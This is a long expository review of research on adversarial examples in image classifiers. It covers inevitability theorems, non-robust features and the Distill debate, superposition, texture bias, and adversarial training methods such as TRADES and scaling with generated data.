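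Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers every possible classifier, including one with no test errors. They treat images as points in a cube, with each of the n numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, even meaningless static, and that the class in question receives at most half of the cube. It also assumes that the images of this class have a density that never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that they fill the cube evenly. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

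1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. Two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is small.

The theorem's weak point is U. Suppose that, within a class, each of an image's 3,072 numbers varies evenly over 81% of its range instead of all of it. U then rises to about 10²⁸¹, and the theorem guarantees nothing even at ε = 10. Real photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The formula also guarantees nothing for the common L-infinity budget of 8/255, even when U is 1. Under the theorem's definition, any change of label is adversarial, even if the picture now shows something else.

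Shafahi and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how the images are distributed, not on dimension alone. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions but leaves the problem essentially the same. They proved that the best achievable robustness is also the same, once the L2 budget doubles to match the larger images. They compared these enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Classifiers were far more fragile on CIFAR-10, probably in part because its images are more varied.

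*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews the inevitability theorems and cites a result that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class occupies a sufficiently small region. Real image classes do appear to lie well apart. The inevitability theorems therefore apply only to certain kinds of data, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them.

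### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Other theorems attribute the fragility to the network. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) assume nothing about the distribution of the inputs. They consider ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that for most such networks and most inputs, a change of roughly 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 2%. Rescaling the weights does not change the sign of the output, so these networks are fragile whether small differences grow or shrink from layer to layer.

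Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in wide two-layer networks with random weights, as long as the width is not exponential in the input dimension d. If inputs have length √d, the output and its gradient both have size about 1, and the gradient stays almost constant until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. A step of length about 1 along the gradient therefore changes the sign of the output, as it would in a linear function. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, at least for random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric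 Inequalities* (2025) extended it to convolutional ones.

Trained networks, however, are not random. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assumed that the training points have the same length, are nearly at right angles to one another, and are fewer than the dimensions. They proved that a robust network exists for such data, but that fitting the data by gradient flow leads to a fragile one. A single small change, added to or subtracted from each training point according to its label, flips the network's output on all of them.

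Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this to new test points and to training sets larger than the number of dimensions. Their data form k round clusters, each with a single label, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles. In an idealised example, 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions have centres exactly at right angles, each at a distance of 100 from the origin. A robust network can give each cluster its own unit, which responds only to inputs near that cluster. An attacker must then move a cluster centre about 71 to flip its label, which is halfway to the centre of a cluster with the other label. A linear classifier that adds up evidence from all 100 centres labels them just as accurately, but an attacker needs to move only 10, because small shifts in all 100 directions add up.

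Frei and colleagues proved that training produces networks with the linear classifier's weakness, however wide they are. The change that fools them depends on the cluster centres, not on the particular network, which fits the observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks. For these data, high dimension gives the attacker many directions to exploit, but the training method makes the network sensitive to them all. The theorem covers only two-layer networks on very tidy data, so it is only a plausible model of what happens with photographs.

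### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the relevant dimension in the trained network itself. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that it comes close to every image, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes.

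To sample the set, they begin with an image of pure random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "cat", keep every pixel value within its legal range, and stop when the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the resulting images occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

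(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With realistic numbers of samples, it underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two measures gave about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, with the confidence threshold lowered to 80%, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

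They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The set contained all images with a similarity score of at least 0.6 to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and its participation ratio was over 135,000. A control using a string of random letters gave a statistically indistinguishable result, so the measured dimension is weak evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The threshold is also oddly high. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a short description, so the set for "bedroom" probably leaves out most pictures of bedrooms.

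To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

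The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension. Dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell to about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero in the networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 in those with the lowest. Starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances but the same ordering of networks, and the ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a few low-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, the samples looked like recognisable dogs, deer or horses, but elsewhere they mostly looked like noise.

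### Do the measurements support the explanation?

Salvatore and colleagues infer from these dimensions that networks confidently assign a class to exponentially many images that people would not put in that class. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from either measure of dimension. A network's confidence varies continuously with its input, so an image above the 90% threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any of the 3,072 dimensions. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, in both robust and fragile networks. So does the set of images that people call cats, since people still see a cat when every pixel changes slightly. The figure of 10 to 20 describes only a collection of photographs, which doesn't include every image a person would recognise.

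The participation ratio also ignores size. If all the samples moved a thousand times closer to their average, the ratio would stay the same, but the volume they occupy would shrink to almost nothing. In the ellipsoid formula, too, dimension alone doesn't determine distance. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at an expected squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues got a much shorter distance because they chose the radii to match an estimate of the standard network's volume.

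The sampling method may even explain the most striking number. A million images of pure noise, the number of samples that Salvatore and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, would give a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

This is almost exactly the result reported for the standard network. The sampler starts from noise and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. In a fragile network, a very small change is enough, so the samples are still nearly pure noise. The result confirms that an image the network classifies as "cat" lies close to almost any noise image, but this restates the fragility without explaining what causes it.

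The ten classes have to share the cube of possible images, because no image can be both more than 90% "cat" and more than 90% "dog". But a class can be close to much of the cube without filling it. By the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues used for their theorem, at least half of the cube is within an L2 distance of about 3.7 of any set that takes up one part in 10²⁰ of it. Concentration of measure can therefore explain why noise images are close to every class without relying on the dimension of the class. It explains less about photographs, which make up a tiny part of the cube and could all be in the other half.

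The correlation across 18 networks does not show that low dimension causes robustness either. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and training a network to resist attacks could lower the dimension as a side effect. The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on photographs they classify correctly, so the sampler has to push them harder to reach 90%. Like Kent's ratio, the perceptual manifold depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the labels. One of the networks also fits the hypothesis poorly. It had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratio for "frog" was 3,016, close to the maximum. A better test would train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds at the same level of confidence and then check whether they resist attacks.

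Human vision is evidence against any explanation that relies only on the dimension of the images. Daniely and Schacham point out that adversarial examples are puzzling only because humans do the same task without being fooled. If a theorem showed that every classifier of photographs must be vulnerable to small adversarial changes, it would apply to people too. The comparison is imperfect because attackers can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, and human vision may have weaknesses that nobody knows how to search for. Still, the changes that fool networks don't change most people's answers, even though both receive the same pixels. High dimension lets an attacker combine thousands of tiny changes, but they produce a wrong answer only if the classifier's rule responds to them.

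## What rule has a fragile classifier learned?

A classifier trained to label dog photographs may rely on any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Nothing in its training requires it to use the features people would use, such as ears, a muzzle and a tail, though people tend to assume it does when it labels thousands of photographs correctly. An invisible change to a photograph may therefore be a large one under the rule the classifier follows.

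Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) stated this idea as definitions and tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In the title, "bugs" means accidental faults of one particular network, and "features" means patterns that predict the label on new photographs.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

The definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A measure of how furry the picture looks would be one example. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

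average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but fails the second condition, because an attacker can cancel or reverse the connection.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out exactly how much an attacker can take away. With an L2 budget of ε, the worst-case average is

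ρ − ε/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction. Suppose that ρ is 0.6 and the budget is 0.5. If the images vary a lot in that direction, with σ = 5, the attack costs only 0.1 and the feature still works. If σ is 0.25, the attack costs 2, and the feature now points firmly to the wrong class. Since ρ can't exceed 1, any linear feature whose σ is smaller than the budget is non-robust, however well it predicts the label.

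Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. The directions made of fine detail were less robust than the others, but each was also less useful on its own. Adding many of them together produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust, much like the invented cat-and-dog classifier with its 3,072 small weights.

### Stripped pictures and mislabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with a network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and assumed that it relied mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, they picked a second photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produced almost the same response in the network's last internal layer as the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first photograph's label. Patterns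 that the robust network didn't use stayed roughly as they were in the random photograph, so they no longer predicted the label.

They then trained a new network on these stripped pictures in the standard way and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one.

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
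|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Stripped | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on stripped pictures saw no attacks during training, yet it resisted many of them, so fragility depends partly on the data. But its robustness fades quickly as the attack budget grows. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity budgets and got a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where their adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They argue that the new network had learned new non-robust features from the stripped pictures. When they used it to strip the pictures a second time, the results looked more like the control pictures than like the first stripped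 set. On this view, removing patterns from a dataset can't fully determine which rule a network learns from it.

The better-known experiment does the opposite and keeps only the non-robust features. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to alter the photograph so that an ordinary network would assign it that class. They then labeled the altered photograph with the target class. In one version, the target was random. In the other, it was always the next class on CIFAR-10's list, so birds were labeled "cat" and cats were labeled "deer". The photographs look unaltered to a person, so the labels look wrong.

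A new network trained only on these pictures was right on 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs in the random version and 43.7% in the next-class version. Guessing would give 10%. On nine animal classes drawn from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The next-class result is more surprising. Every training picture that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so a network that learned from the visible content would classify an ordinary cat as a deer and score close to zero. The only pictures labelled "cat" looked like birds. The network must have learned to recognise real cats from the faint changes that PGD had made to those pictures, which means that real photographs of cats contain similar patterns. High-dimensional geometry might explain why there are errors close to every image, but it doesn't explain why another network can learn to recognise cats from those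 errors.

### Why attacks transfer

If the patterns are in the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses a pattern for one network will reverse it for another. This would explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on next-class pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This trend is consistent with shared features, though five designs is a small sample.

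*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger ones that people recognise. If so, attacks made using a robust network should transfer to other networks better than attacks made using an ordinary one, and in the paper's experiments they did.

### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the experiment with mislabelled pictures. The dispute was therefore about what the results meant.

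Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether faint traces of robust features could explain these results. PGD might, for example, make a picture slightly bluer when the target is an aeroplane. Goh trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled pictures using only ten features known to be robust. In the random version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so part of that result comes from robust features. In the next-class version, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so that version is the better evidence.

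Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled pictures even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept only the 18,768 photographs it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

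*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original researchers had this sort of copying in mind. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a network trained on that mistake still learns that green goes with frogs. Copying a rule helps on ordinary photographs only if the rule uses patterns that are useful there. But Wallace's result weakens one inference. A network's ability to learn from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the patterns are invisible or non-robust, since green backgrounds are visible and robust.

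The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that appear to contain no features. The method changes PGD's objective. At each step, it lowers the sum of two losses:

loss of the attacked network on the wrong label + average loss of ten other networks on the true label.

The ten other networks have the same design and training data as the target but different random starts. The attack must therefore find a change that fools the target without changing the other networks' predictions. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this succeeded 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the examples produced the same wrong label on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

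Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these pictures. The new network got 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right. It gave 75.9% of them the next class on the list, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed. With ordinary PGD, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible content had more influence than the hidden patterns even there. (In a version with an L2 budget, the hidden patterns came out slightly ahead, by 33.2% to 27.3%.)

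Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile features and the fragility comes entirely from fitting wrong labels. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

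Goh and Nakkiran also criticized Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of useful, non-robust features. Goh pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran considered the definition empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition was too loose but argued that the next-class experiment is stricter, because an attack on Goh's mixture would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the result would then learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

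Ilyas et al. replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They claimed that fixing every bug would still leave networks fragile as long as useful non-robust features remain in the data. Nakkiran's construction doesn't contradict this claim. It strengthens the proposed link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing useful from the examples that didn't transfer to other networks.

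### More features than neurons

Another explanation is based on how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which describe a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each property a layer represents, such as "has wheels", corresponds to a direction in this space. They also call these properties features. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but a layer can represent more than n features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It normally does little harm because most features are absent from any given image.

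Suppose that a layer with two neurons has to store three amounts of evidence, for "dog", "truck" and "horse". The direction for dog is (1, 0), the direction for truck is (0, 1), and the direction for horse lies midway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The layer multiplies each direction by its amount of evidence and adds the results. The network then scores each class by measuring how far this sum reaches along the class's direction:

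- dog score = dog + 0.71 × horse
- truck score = truck + 0.71 × horse
- horse score = horse + 0.71 × (dog + truck)

An image with one unit of dog evidence and nothing else scores 1 for dog, 0 for truck and 0.71 for horse, so the answer is "dog". The smallest change an attacker can make to bring the horse score level with the dog score has a straight-line length of 0.36. It lowers the dog evidence to 0.87, raises the horse evidence to 0.13 and raises the truck evidence to 0.31. The dog and horse scores are then both about 0.96, and the slightest further push makes the answer "horse". Most of the change is added truck evidence, which has nothing to do with dogs or horses, and the dog evidence is still by far the strongest. With a third neuron, all three directions could be at right angles, and the attacker would need a change of 0.71, enough to make the horse evidence equal to the dog evidence.

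The angles between the directions matter as well as the number of features. If the three were 120 degrees apart, the class with the most evidence would always get the highest score, despite the overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved the general rule behind this example for linear networks. The best attack changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the target class's direction and the original class's. They trained small networks to find the largest of several sums after squeezing the inputs through a narrow layer. PGD's changes matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the layer had one dimension for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed.

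Experiments with the same networks suggest a second explanation for why attacks transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This fits well with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which similar data also lead to similar weaknesses.

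Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. When this layer had only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions for ten classes in their last layer, but their robust accuracy is still near zero, so overlap between classes there probably isn't the main reason they are fragile. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but it is much harder to measure.

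Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer in the data led the networks to store more features, and they became more vulnerable as they stored more, except for a dip in vulnerability when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

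In a full-sized ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They had to measure it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's output into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition, although other differences between the networks could have the same effect. PGD images activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did.

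Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence can't establish how much of the fragility it causes. Stevinson and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. The invented cat-and-dog classifier supports the "not necessary" part, since it has a single score and nothing in superposition, yet small changes to the input easily flip its answer.

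### Texture, and changes that go unnoticed

A network's rule can also differ from the human one in ways people can see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures whose shape and texture suggested different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People chose the class that matched the shape about 96% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so in only about 22% of the cases where it named one of the two classes. Training on pictures repainted so that texture no longer predicted the label raised this share to about 81%.

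Larger models have narrowed the gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its largest model classified images by shape 87% of the time. Texture bias therefore depends on the data and scale of training. However, a preference for shape doesn't imply resistance to attack, because the test for it uses large, visible changes, while an attacker makes small ones.

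Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used a network that can run backwards from output to image. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining internal values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, so the network gave it the first image's label with the same confidence, although a person would see a different object.

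Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make this failure worse. Suppose a perturbation budget is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into something people read as a 5. A network that gives the same answer everywhere within that budget must be wrong about one of the two. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within budgets that certain networks provably withstood. Human labellers changed their answers, but the networks did not. High robust accuracy is therefore desirable only if the true class stays the same throughout the budget.

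### Are the flips lawful or erratic?

The *Distill* exchange established that both features and bugs exist, but not how common each is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this for a CIFAR-10 network by training four more copies from different random starts. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered image moved the copies' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. If the fraction was below a tenth, the attack had barely affected the copies, which suggests a bug.

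| L-infinity budget | Share of successful attacks below a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most of the adversarial examples PGD finds are bugs when the attacker can change very little, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. An attacker who looks for bugs can still find them at 8/255, as Nakkiran's attack did nearly every time.

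Small changes to an image also often undo bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts to adversarial images. The classifier kept the wrong label for ordinary PGD images about 95% of the time, but went back to the correct label for images built by Nakkiran's method about 86% of the time.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, however, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They therefore regard these features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such shortcuts are not confined to everyday photographs.

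The shortcuts can mislead a network even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust one alone on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from that 4.3% corrected the ordinary network's answer on nearly a third. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of these photographs onto other pictures, the network gave those pictures the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misleads only in combination with the rest of the picture. Cropping 2% off the edges changed which photographs only the robust network got right. About a third dropped out of that group, and a similar number of others replaced them. Some turnover is expected, because photographs on which two networks disagree are often borderline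 cases, but the number of such errors is still much easier to predict than which photographs they will affect.

People can also predict the flips to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to each adversarial image and did better than chance on most of them.

At the perturbation sizes researchers usually study, most of the label changes that standard attacks find seem predictable, because they follow patterns that different networks learn from the same training data. An attack on a substitute network therefore often produces the same wrong label on the original. Bugs are less predictable, since finding them requires access to the particular network, and retraining it from a new random start would move them.

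## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

In adversarial training, an attack first alters each training image to raise the network's error as much as possible within a set limit on the change, and the network then learns from the altered image with the original label. Patterns that an attacker can easily reverse no longer help the network in training, even if they predict the label well on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their single-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues developed the version that most later work has used.

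They wrote the aim as one objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The change δ can be any change the budget allows. The inner part is an attack on a network with fixed weights, and the outer part is ordinary training on the worst version of each image. If the inner maximum were close to zero for some image, the network would classify that image correctly under every allowed change, including changes nobody had tried. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD.

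### One training step

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, for 7 rounds in the case of CIFAR-10.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient and throw the altered images away. The network has now changed, so the next batch needs fresh attacks.

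Step 3 holds δ fixed, even though the worst δ shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this. If δ is already the worst possible change, adjusting it slightly can't raise the loss, so to a first approximation only the direct effect of the weights counts. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, whereas ReLU networks have kinks and PGD is approximate. In practice, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

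The invented cat-and-dog classifier shows which patterns survive adversarial training. Suppose one of its 3,072 inputs averages m above some neutral value in cats and m below it in dogs. A positive weight w on this input adds wm to the average correct score on ordinary images, but only w(m − ε) on attacked ones, because the attacker moves the input by ε against the label. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, an input with m = 0.05 still helps. If m is 0.02, any weight on the input lowers the average correct score on attacked images, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. Ordinary training would have used both inputs, so the classifier loses real evidence about cats and dogs when it gives up the weaker one.

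### The first results

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. On MNIST, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network classified 89.3% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

The attack used in training had to be strong. Networks trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to PGD. The network also had to be large. Very small networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD, they gave every image the same label.

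Attacks built on an ordinary copy of the CIFAR-10 network barely affected the robust one, which kept an accuracy of 86.0%. Attacks built on a second robust copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely on different patterns from ordinary networks, and that robust networks share these patterns.

### A different loss, and when to stop

Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into two parts:

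robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

An image counts towards the boundary error if the network labels it correctly but gives some allowed variant another label. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

loss(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the network's list of confidences, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image. The second penalizes changes in the confidences as the image is perturbed within the budget, and doesn't use the label. Raising β makes the network's answers more stable under perturbation but less accurate on clean images.

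RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. It gives TRADES a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%, so about 15 points of its error are ordinary and 32 are boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' method has 87.14% and 44.04% with the same network design. (The leaderboard tested TRADES at a very slightly smaller budget.)

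Much of that improvement may have had little to do with the new loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that if adversarial training runs too long, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In ordinary training, a network can usually keep fitting its training images without doing worse on the test set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical case, in which a ResNet-18's robust test accuracy jumps at epoch 100, when the training procedure first reduces its step size, and then declines.

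Rice and colleagues kept the version of the network from the point in training when its robustness peaked. With this change alone, the older method scores 53.42% on RobustBench, about the same as TRADES, though with a network twice as wide. None of the other standard remedies they tried did significantly better by itself.

### More pictures

Overfitting usually means that a network has too few training examples for its task. Several RobustBench entries use the same design, WideResNet-70-16, but different training images.

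| Images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also differ in smaller ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the images. But clean and robust accuracy rise together, which suggests that gains in robustness don't always reduce clean accuracy. The benefit from generated images is more surprising than the benefit from real ones, because the generators learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images. The generated images presumably help by filling the space between those training images with plausible examples, so that the network can't fit the training set by memorising it.

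Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work out how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For perfect images, their main formula for the test loss was

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The fit supplies the other values. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and both B and E grow as the images get worse.

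According to the fits, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same amount of computation reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network then reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

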